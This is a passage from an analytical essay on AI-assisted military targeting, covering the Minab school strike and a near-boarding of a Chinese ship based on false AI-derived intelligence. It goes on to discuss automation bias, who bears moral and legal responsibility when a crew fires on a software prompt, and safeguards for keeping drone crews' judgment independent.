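The fullest official account comes from a UN fact-finding mission. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission found that two American missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. Iranian state media gave a toll of 182. The Pentagon had published no findings by late October.

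Everything known about the software comes from the press. EconoTimes also summarises a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources were involved in the Pentagon's review. The sources said that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that the Maven Smart System included it among its recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which runs the war, placed too much confidence in such recommendations. Specialists in preventing civilian harm didn't assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. A spokesman quoted by TribLive denied that only one person was doing the work, but gave no other number.

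People could have discovered the school quite easily. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between it and the neighbouring base, and an image from December 2025 shows people apparently playing in the yard, according to 袁 (2026) in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese state news agency report that relays CNN's findings. Two American target databases also carried warnings that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.

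Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, seems to give a competing account. His sources blame the analysts who compiled the target list over many years and overlooked changes in the images. They think AI would probably not have made this error, and that even an internet search could have prevented it. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, likewise told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

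The two accounts are compatible if the press reports are accurate. People left a wrong entry in a database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people trusted the recommendation without checking the entry. Automation would then help explain why nobody caught the error, but not where it began. A ten-year-old record may look more reliable when it appears in a new list of targets.

The commanders who bypassed the database warnings seem to have accepted output that helped them move quickly and dismissed output that would have slowed them down. Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person may have known nothing about the school.

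### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

The near-boarding of a Chinese ship during the same war is the only one of these cases in which somebody caught the mistake in time. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The intelligence report, about nuclear components, had circulated across the US military that spring. Officials called off the operation after they found that a chatbot had misidentified the material aboard, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the intelligence report "almost started a war."

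Keating thinks this looks like "a textbook example" of automation bias. That may be right, but the public facts don't establish it. The term fits if the analyst had a cargo manifest that contradicted the chatbot and believed the chatbot anyway. If the analyst never looked for a manifest, complacency is a better description. The analyst could also have passed on the chatbot's answer with a warning that somebody later removed.

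The slow pace of the operation probably helped, because intercepting a ship takes planning and other people had time to examine the claim before anyone acted on it. A target on a list of a thousand for the opening day of a war may never be examined that way.

### What the cases share and what secrecy hides

| Case | Information from the system | Time available | Evidence against the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
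| Tornado, 2003 | Wrong | About a minute | Possibly at headquarters, which the crew couldn't properly reach |
| F-18, 2003 | Wrong | Very short | Enough to abort, according to the Army board |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Correct | About seven minutes | Altitude readings and the civilian code |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | No known recommendation | More than three hours | Analysts' reports of children |
| Kabul, 2021 | No known recommendation | About eight hours | A child on the video |
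| Barisha, 2019 | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Minab, 2026 | Out of date, reportedly | Unclear | Satellite images and database warnings |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Wrong, reportedly | Enough to find the mistake | Unknown |

In most of these cases, somebody had or could have obtained evidence against the attack, but it didn't change the decision. People had usually received an early claim about the target and interpreted later information in light of it. The claim came from software in the Patriot cases, from a colleague on the *Vincennes* and from human intelligence in Kabul. Sceptics are right that a person's approval may add little once people believe such a claim. But early claims had the same effect when they didn't come from a machine, so removing the software wouldn't solve the problem.

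Time helped less than both sides in the debate tend to assume. The crew that shot down the Tornado had too little time, and another minute might have saved the jet. The crews over Uruzgan and Kabul had hours, but they spent part of that time growing more certain of a mistake. A minimum decision time, such as ARI wants, would therefore help crews who can test the claim that a target is hostile more than crews who only keep watching the same video.

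These cases can't show how often people fire on wrong prompts. They are known because something went badly wrong and somebody was able to find out. The Patriot's victims were allied airmen, whose own services knew where they had been flying. Journalists could visit Ahmadi's family in Kabul, and their reporting led the Pentagon to admit its mistake. If a crew kills a farmer in a remote part of Somalia because of a wrong label, the strike may be recorded as a success. Cases in which a crew rejected a wrong prompt are even less likely to become public, which probably makes human checks look worse than they are.

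For each strike, investigators would still need to know whether software first marked the target, who saw the prompt, what else they looked at and for how long. The military may already hold much of this in system logs and recordings, but secrecy can keep such information from the people who most need it. Cohen's sources say Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews from the Minab investigation, although the interviews contained material that might have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes in strikes they were still ordering.

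## Who decides and who is responsible when a crew fires on a prompt

Even with every log and recording of a strike, investigators would have to judge whose decision it was. The question is clearest when nothing goes wrong, as with the crew described earlier who took two seconds to accept a correct label on a truckload of fighters. Suppose their pilot had an hour to decide, a clear picture and permission to refuse, but approved the strike without looking at the men. The law of war allows attacks on fighters, so if she did something wrong, it was in how she decided.

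### What makes a decision a person's own

A decision to kill seems to belong to a person who knows the reasons for it, has time to weigh them, and could refuse. The pilot had time and could have refused, but the only reason she knew for the strike was that software had labelled the truck.

The pilot's ignorance is a poor excuse, because she could have ended it by looking. Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people are responsible for ignorance that comes from carelessness, since they had the power to take care. By that standard she is fully responsible for the strike, even though she never judged the target. If the men had been farmers, she would have killed them in the same way. She took that risk needlessly, and only luck kept her from killing innocent people.

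A lack of time or freedom excuses people at least partly. If the pilot of a small attack drone has three seconds and no way to check a marker, much of the responsibility passes to whoever planned the attack that way.

It is less clear whether a pilot must examine the evidence herself. Crews often act on other people's word, for example when a ground controller tells them where friendly soldiers are. But they can ask the controller how he knows, whereas a box marked "0.84" comes with no explanation. Engineers could add one, but *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that nobody has time to study explanations in fast combat. A pilot who had studied how often the detector was right in similar terrain would have a good reason to trust its labels in general, but she still wouldn't know what made these particular men a target.

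Permission to refuse may also mean little if crews are blamed for refusing. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, asked people online to judge a drone pilot whose commanders and lawyers had approved a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing. A child was in the danger area. In the first experiment, 26% thought it morally wrong for the pilot to cancel the strike, while 15% thought it wrong to launch it. In a later experiment, people blamed the pilot over 20 points more, on a 100-point scale, for cancelling than for launching. The gap was 8.5 points if the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

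Most participants wanted the strike to go ahead, so they might be kinder to a pilot who doubted that the target was hostile. Still, a crew probably gets less freedom from a "reject" button than from a commander who tells them beforehand that they may use it.

### Meaningful human control as a moral idea

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. At least one of those people must also understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

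The hasty pilot's strike could meet both conditions. If the software reliably marked only trucks that her commander would rightly consider hostile, and the commander understood its limits, the strike would be under meaningful human control even if she judged nothing herself. The Red Cross also asks for human agency and intent in the decision to kill. People who agree that control must be meaningful may therefore disagree about whether the crew must exercise it.

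*Human-controllable AI* (2025) separates meaningful control, which concerns ethics and law, from effective control, which concerns how well people and systems carry out a task. It warns that a designer who focuses only on efficiency may accidentally weaken meaningful control. A crew that quickly approves accurate prompts has effective control in this sense, and may look well supervised in performance reports even if its meaningful control is weak.

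### Killing people on a classification

People who object on grounds of dignity usually make one of two claims, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes. The first is that nobody may treat the people in the truck as mere objects of calculation. The second is that the people who attack them must deliberate and answer for what they decide.

A puzzle from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) helps to explain the first claim. Cohen imagined a rodeo where only 499 of the 1,000 spectators had paid. Any given spectator is more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet it seems unfair to make him pay on that evidence alone, because it has nothing to do with what he did. A detector's label is better evidence, since it comes from a picture of the actual truck. But a prompt based on a man's age, his phone contacts and the roads he uses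 is closer to the rodeo evidence, because it may show only that he resembles people who were fighters.

The best reply to the dignity objection is that armies already kill without judging individuals. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away knows nothing about the soldiers in it, but the law of war lets him attack them because they are enemy soldiers, whatever each has done. If this is acceptable, dignity can't require a separate judgment about every person killed.

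But the reply doesn't justify firing on a prompt. Before the gunner fired, somebody decided that the trench held enemy soldiers. When a pilot accepts a label without looking, it's possible that nobody has decided that the truck is military. The dignity argument is therefore more convincing if it only requires a person to judge that the target is military. A commander could meet this requirement for a whole area at once, for example by establishing that only military vehicles use a stretch of the front line.

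The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similarly qualified view in *Robots and respect*, finding that the usual criticisms of autonomous weapons did not rule out their use in limited roles against particular kinds of target. He then drew on Thomas Nagel's idea in *War and Massacre* (1972) that even in war, people must direct their hostility at others as persons, and for reasons that concern them. Sparrow thought this gave critics a weaker basis for their case than they had supposed, but one strong enough to support a ban.

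No experiment can settle what people owe to those they kill, but some commanders have shared the intuition. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, quote the British air chief marshal Sir Brian Burridge, who expected future wars to need "someone feeling the texture of what is going on". His reasons were partly practical. He thought an army with no emotional connection to a war would struggle to win over the local population.

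### Whether anyone is left to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. The designers built it to make its own choices, so they can't fairly be held responsible for each one. The commander can't predict or control those choices, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

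When a crew fires on a prompt, a person still pulls the trigger, but blame for a mistake could be spread so widely that little of it falls on any one person. Suppose engineers honestly report that a detector is 99% accurate, a commander relies on their tests, and a pilot accepts the detector's label while soldiers on the ground are calling for help. If the label is wrong, each of them acted fairly reasonably, and each can blame the others.

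*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes a gap in culpability, when nobody can legitimately be blamed, from a gap in accountability, when the people involved can't explain a decision to others. Prompts seem more likely to cause a gap in accountability. The hasty pilot is clearly to blame for not looking, but if the men had been farmers, she couldn't have told their families why the truck had seemed hostile.

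The usual answer is that commanders are responsible, and they are responsible for their own choices, such as using a detector in a town where nobody has tested it. That would cover many wrong prompts, though not one that occurred despite careful testing. The doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law fits these cases poorly. Under it, a commander answers for crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, but an honest mistake about a target usually isn't one, and a detector isn't a subordinate.

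Others try to close the gap completely. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a person remains responsible because nothing would have happened if they hadn't started the system. This identifies someone who helped cause the deaths, but a person can cause harm without deserving blame. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone accept responsibility in advance in exchange for the prestige of a high office. The victims' families would then know who must answer to them. But promising to take the blame doesn't make a person deserve it, and a junior sensor operator is much less able than a general to refuse such a bargain.

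### When the crew takes the blame

The person blamed for a failure may have had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator in this position absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level they had to judge, and managers had put up with a faulty filter for weeks. Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded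 guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber.

Elish doesn't think operators always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to detect the error, and investigators had spent months studying it before most people heard about the accidents. She expects operators to be blamed when an accident becomes public immediately and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it. A drone crew whose approval is on record would fit that description after a well-publicised strike.

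An Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot officer in the F-18 shootdown, although he had acted largely as his training encouraged. But the Pentagon punished nobody after the Kabul strike. Elish studied public perceptions of blame in a few accidents she selected, so her work can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly or what courts would decide.

Crews still deserve blame for some mistakes. The hasty pilot isn't a scapegoat, because she could easily have looked. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a flight simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer commission and omission errors. If crews respond the same way, holding them accountable would make them check more. But accountability can only help with mistakes they have the time and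 evidence to catch, and blaming them for other mistakes would be unfair and useless.

### Following software that makes fewer mistakes

Supporters of automation can reply that the victims would care more about surviving than about who decided. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argues that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait before firing at somebody who may be harmless. It also doesn't feel anger or fear and could combine information faster than a soldier. Arkin thinks robots could eventually obey the law of war better than people do, which he considers a low bar. He cites a US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

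Drone crews already have some of these advantages. A Reaper pilot in Nevada is in no danger and can wait. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states must use autonomous weapons if these obey the law as well as human-controlled drones do and reduce the risk to troops. But a crew far from the fighting already avoids the physical danger, and the remaining risk is mainly moral and psychological.

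Arkin's argument is harder to answer when software makes fewer mistakes than the crew. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argued that a person should follow an authority if doing so makes them more likely to do what they already have good reason to do. By this reasoning, a pilot with reason to avoid killing civilians should follow a detector that recognises them better than she does. Raz allowed that in some matters it's more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing a spouse is an obvious example. This is much harder to say about a strike, because a pilot's mistake can kill somebody else.

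People who value human judgment for its own sake can reduce the deaths it causes by treating advice to fire and advice to hold fire differently. Crew members could hold fire whenever software warned that a target might be civilian, but fire only after judging the target themselves. This would use the software's accuracy to spare people, but crews would also hold fire on more real targets, which can be deadly for soldiers under attack.

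The argument also assumes that the software is more accurate than the crew, but the Pentagon has released no error rates comparing the two in combat. Even if the software were more accurate on average, the crew would still have to judge whether it was more reliable than they were where they were operating.

### How an interface can weaken a sense of responsibility

A crew might be responsible for a strike without feeling responsible. Cummings argues that an interface can act as a moral buffer that gives people psychological distance from the harm they do. The buffer can come from physical distance, a game-like screen, or a feeling that the computer is in charge. One military planning tool she describes had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. A buffer can also make it easier for people to switch off their own moral standards in order to do wrong, which the psychologist Albert Bandura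 calls moral disengagement.

Cummings's medical example resembles the problem of prompts. Hospitals used a system called APACHE to predict when further treatment of a patient would be futile. Its designers meant it only as an aid. Cummings feared that after many accurate predictions, busy staff would let its prediction determine what they did and feel that the computer had made the decision to end life support.

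She presented the buffer as a possibility, and her evidence was indirect. She cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 35% of participants refused to go on giving what they thought were electric shocks to someone in another room, compared with 70% when they could see him. Milgram reported that the people in the 70% group also had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate, so touch may have mattered as much as sight. It is also uncertain how well findings about distance apply to drone crews, because a Reaper crew may watch a man for hours and then see his body, which few bomber crews ever did.

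Newer experiments have tested the effect of software more directly. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions and greyed out the rest, though they could also reject every action. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, but they didn't hold the developer more responsible. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

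A crew that can only approve or reject a prompt is in much the same position as the participants with one action. Participants in all the groups rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such "pseudo-choices". But the participants with one action may have felt less responsible because they really had less control. A moral buffer is more worrying when people could have prevented something, as the hasty pilot could, and still feel less responsible for it.

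*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) is closer to military work. Cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk to others. They reported less responsibility when they worked with an AI. However, an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the morally difficult situations, so working with an AI may affect the responsibility people report more than their sense of agency.

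People also use software as cover for behaving badly. Rahwan (2025), in *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*, reports 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants, who were less honest when they delegated tasks to AI. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in sharing out money gave less of it away. These results may not apply to drone crews, who gain nothing by killing the wrong person, but crews do have a reason to avoid guilt. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that this could lead operators to defer to a system even when their own judgment is better. They add that this buffer against guilt may protect operators from moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something terribly wrong. A military that removed the buffer would have to take better care of its crews.

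### Whether crews lose the ability to judge

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, is more concerned with the effects of automation over a whole career. Following Aristotle, she thinks people acquire moral judgment through practice, as they learn a craft. Soldiers learn restraint by repeatedly deciding when to use force, guided by people who already do it well. Approving or vetoing a machine's choices requires a much narrower set of skills, especially with only seconds to decide. Supervisors might eventually have authority over decisions they never learned to make. Vallor calls this loss moral deskilling.

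It resembles Bainbridge's worry about plant operators, but the skills at risk are different. A sensor operator might still recognise a rifle but no longer judge well whether the man holding it is a fighter or a shepherd, or what to do when a wounded fighter starts crawling away. Vallor thinks such a loss would matter even if the software were accurate and no more civilians died, because in her view the ability to judge when force is right is part of what separates soldiers from mercenaries.

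One objection is that soldiers rarely have time for moral reflection. Vallor answers that moral experts can quickly see what to do without working through principles, and that this ability takes practice. She also accepts that computers have given many workers more skilled jobs, so whether a particular system deskills people is an empirical question. Tracking software might give a crew more practice at judging the people in a truck if it left more time to study them, but not if commanders had already approved the target and wanted only a quick confirmation.

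No one seems to have tested this on drone crews. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, expects military ethics to fade over a long period, but argues from theory. *Robots in the moral loop* notes that most research on how machines influence moral choices has used only short interactions. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* questions whether deskilling is the right concept. Deskilling is a plausible danger, but so far there is much less evidence for it than for the moral buffer. A military could test for it by asking crews to judge difficult scenes without labels, before and after a year of working with prompts.

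### The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one and to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. Attackers must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. If they are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to assume that he is.

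The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law treats the duty to verify as binding in every armed conflict. Britain and several other states understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

Whether accepting a prompt is enough therefore depends on the situation. The hasty pilot could easily have looked at the truck. Unless other people had already verified the target, the attack broke the duty to verify, even though the men were fighters. Her commander may share the fault or bear most of it, because several people can plan and decide on a strike. If analysts had watched the truck all morning, her own look might have added little to the verification, but she would still have had to watch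 the truck for signs that the attack should stop.

A case from 1999 shows how far a crew may rely on others. An American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. The databases meant to catch such errors didn't show the embassy's current location. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal called the duty to verify targets "high but not absolute". It said the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, since another agency had given them the wrong information.

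The outcome was close to the responsibility gap that Sparrow feared, though it happened years before anyone used AI to find targets. The case is a limited precedent for drones because the bomber's crew had coordinates and little chance of discovering the mistake from the air, whereas a Reaper crew usually has a camera pointed at the target and time to use it.

How often a system is wrong also matters. In the first worked example, most prompts were false, so accepting one could hardly count as verification. The law seems to require crews to review such prompts carefully wherever practically possible. If tests in the same conditions showed that nearly every prompt was right, and a crew couldn't improve on the software by looking, accepting a prompt might be enough. This is most plausible for objects like tanks or radars, because recognising the object nearly settles whether it is military,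 and much less plausible for people, whose status can remain in doubt even when the label "armed person" is correct.

The pilot of a small attack drone may have time only to glance at a marker. But the duty also applies to those who planned the attack, who may have chosen the drone, the distance at which its link would fail and the number of targets per pilot. If they could reasonably have allowed another minute for checking, the pilot's lack of time doesn't excuse them.

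## Training, displays and rules meant to keep a crew's judgment independent

Giving a crew more time to check a target doesn't ensure that they will use it well. Some crews won't look at the target. Others will look but still defer to the software's label, or make the same mistake as the software because they see the same poor picture. Each failure needs a different safeguard. Nobody seems to have published a test of any safeguard on armed drone crews, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as aviation and medicine.

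### Practising with software that makes mistakes

A crew that has seen only correct prompts has learned that checking them is a waste of time. Instructors can correct this by including wrong prompts in simulator sessions. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated plant with software that diagnosed faults. Some students saw wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the software could be wrong. The first group later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, though still less than they should have.

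Teaching people about automation bias also helps, but perhaps with only one kind of mistake. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that such training made people in a flight simulator less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems the software hadn't reported. This may be because a prompt reminds a crew of the training, and a problem the software misses produces no prompt. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so a military shouldn't assume that a pilot and a sensor operator provide two separate checks.

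The practice errors need to resemble the detector's real ones. A crew who practise on absurd mistakes, such as a cow labelled "tank", may still accept a shovel labelled "rifle". Too many errors could also teach crews to reject correct prompts. The Australian cadets whose labels were wrong half the time often stopped trusting them, which would be a harmful habit with a detector that is right 99% of the time. Instructors should therefore count the correct prompts that trainees reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

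A simulator can also show operators how much they defer to the system, which combat rarely does. After a session, it could list how long they looked before accepting each prompt and which of those prompts were wrong. The closest evidence, from a 2023 experiment with 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (*Knowing About Knowing*), is mixed. A tutorial that exposed an AI's mistakes helped people who had overestimated their own performance rely on the AI more sensibly, but it may have had the opposite effect on people who had underestimated themselves.

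Such a score is reliable only if it is based on many wrong prompts. An operator who rejects all of 20 could still accept up to one in seven over the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 60 straight rejections, that limit falls to about one in 20. A military might need several sessions to measure one operator, and would have to repeat them because habits change.

### Working without the software

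Regular work without the detector is meant to keep crews from depending on it. The best evidence that people need such practice comes from colonoscopy, where software draws boxes around possible growths on live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics before and after they introduced such software. In examinations done without it, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after. Changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the drop, but the task is similar to a sensor operator's.

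Militaries would need to choose carefully which skills crews practise. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, but many struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display and to recognise instrument failures. A drone crew's equivalent of hand-flying is keeping a truck in the centre of the picture, and crews may retain that skill longer than the ability to remember which truck is which and why it is under suspicion.

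Even a short period of manual work can help within a single shift. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy returned an automated task to people for ten minutes, and those people then noticed more of the automation's failures. While working manually, however, a drone crew would probably miss some things that a good detector would have found. The detector could keep running with its labels hidden and show them afterwards, or immediately if it detected a threat to friendly troops.

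### Asking for the crew's judgment first

If the crew read the detector's label before forming their own view, they may see what the label led them to expect. A display could instead mark a place without naming what is there, and show the label only after the operator has entered a description such as "pickup, four men, no weapon seen".

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. People liked the most effective designs least, so a military that chose its displays by crews' preferences might well reject them.

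Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. In the robot experiments, people also answered first but still reversed most of the answers that the robot contradicted. Recording an answer seems to help mainly when people can then check which answer is right.

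Having operators record what they see before the system shows its label would also leave useful evidence. If the log showed "no weapon seen" followed a second later by approval of the label "armed", investigators could see that the label had changed the operator's mind. This would take a few seconds per prompt, which a Reaper crew can usually spare but the pilot of a small attack drone often can't.

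### Showing confidence, age and reasons

A crew can adjust their trust in a system only if they can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 flight instructors deal with icing on a simulated aircraft, using an aid that diagnosed where the ice was forming. Instructors who could see how the aid's confidence changed stalled the aircraft less often than those who knew only its overall reliability.

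A target detector's confidence score is less helpful in unfamiliar terrain, where it may stay high even when the label is wrong. The display therefore also needs to show whether the detector has been tested in similar conditions. ARI wants Congress to make vendors document this before they win a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" listing gaps in its training data, the conditions in which it was validated, its known failures and the uses for which it was not certified. A crew flying a drone over a snowy town could then see that the detector had been tested only in the desert. Testing would delay new software, and an enemy who obtained the card would learn where the software was weakest.

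The screen should also show the age of the evidence, which may be a second for video or ten years for a database entry. A date alone won't stop people in a hurry, though, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A stricter design would keep an old entry off the target list until a named person had checked the site again and recorded the check. Staff could still record a check they hadn't made, but the record would carry their name.

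Giving reasons for a label can increase or reduce overreliance on it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In the maze experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard answer much easier to check.

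A useful explanation for a drone crew might highlight the shape that the detector classified as a rifle and replay the clearest two seconds of footage, so the operator could see at once whether it was actually a shovel. A fluent paragraph explaining that a man's phone calls fit a known pattern would be much less useful, because it would sound convincing but give the crew nothing they could check.

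### A second source with different errors

These measures help little if the evidence itself is misleading. The crew then needs another source of evidence that doesn't share the first one's errors, because a second reviewer who always agrees with the first adds nothing, as the worked example showed.

In the Minab case, an independent source apparently existed. Defense One (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency missed the building's change from military use to a school, and that Central Command seems not to have checked its data against imagery from the NGA, a separate agency. Adding reviewers alone might not have helped because, as Albergotti notes, people with the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite pictures.

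For a truck on a road, the second source might be a camera at another angle or a soldier who can see the men. Whoever provides it shouldn't know the system's label beforehand. A controller who asks "Can you confirm the armed men in the truck?" has already suggested the answer, so it is better to ask "What do you see in the truck?" Rewording the question takes no extra time or equipment, but getting a second camera may mean diverting another aircraft, and the truck may be gone before it arrives.

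### Planted false prompts

Planted false prompts address people's tendency to overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wrong labels from a good detector would be about that rare.

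Airports respond to this problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and telling screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. A military could insert wrong labels in a similar way. Experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 suggest that even brief practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback can make people more alert when targets become rare again.

A drone crew tested with false prompts during a live mission could fire a real missile in response to one. Software could reveal the test and block the weapon as soon as somebody accepted the label, but a fault in that software might kill someone or stop a crew from defending troops under fire. Crews might also dismiss a strange but real prompt as another test. Planting wrong labels in recorded video between missions would be safer, although crews who know they are watching a recording may check more carefully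 than usual.

### Limits on workload and the freedom to refuse

A person who supervises too many drones can't check every prompt, even if they want to. Suppose a careful check takes 30 seconds and each drone produces a prompt every five minutes on average, at random times. With four drones, the operator spends 40% of the time checking, and a prompt waits an average of ten seconds. With eight, the operator spends 80% of the time checking, and the average wait is a minute. An operator who sees the queue growing will be tempted to shorten the checks.

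Limiting prompts per hour would do more to preserve careful checking than limiting only the number of drones per person, because one drone over a city may produce more prompts than six over a desert. It would be expensive because it would require more staff, and the armies that want one person to control several drones are partly trying to save staff. Engineers could also meet the limit by raising the detector's threshold, which would make it miss more real targets.

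Crews also need to be able to refuse a prompt without being punished. Civil aviation offers a partial model. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA have usually escaped penalties, which encourages them to admit mistakes. Refusing a strike differs from reporting an error, but crews who expect an interrogation after every refusal have a similar reason to keep quiet about their doubts.

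Commanders could reduce this pressure by reviewing a random sample of approvals as thoroughly as they review refusals. If only refusals require a written explanation, approving is the easier choice. The experiment on correcting emissions data suggests that even a little extra work discourages people from rejecting a system's output. Some refusals will be wrong and let an enemy escape, so the reviews should look for excessive caution too.

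### What a crew can check in five seconds

ARI's main proposal is a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an "autonomous lethal engagement". Operational commanders could waive this minimum if a mission required it and they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, would be exempt.

ARI says that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and gain little after about seven. One of its two sources is a study of drivers, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017). Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the cars. Their judgments of position stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgments of speed were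 still improving at 20.

Five seconds is therefore short even for placing cars on a road, and nobody in that study had to decide whether the people in a car were soldiers. For a crew who first see a target when the prompt appears, a reasonable guess at what they could check is:

| What the crew need to know | Can they check it in five seconds? |
|---|---|
| Is there a vehicle inside the box? | Yes, if the picture is clear |
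| Is it the kind of vehicle on the label? | Often, if they know the type |
| Is a child nearby? | Only if the child is in view and they look beyond the box |
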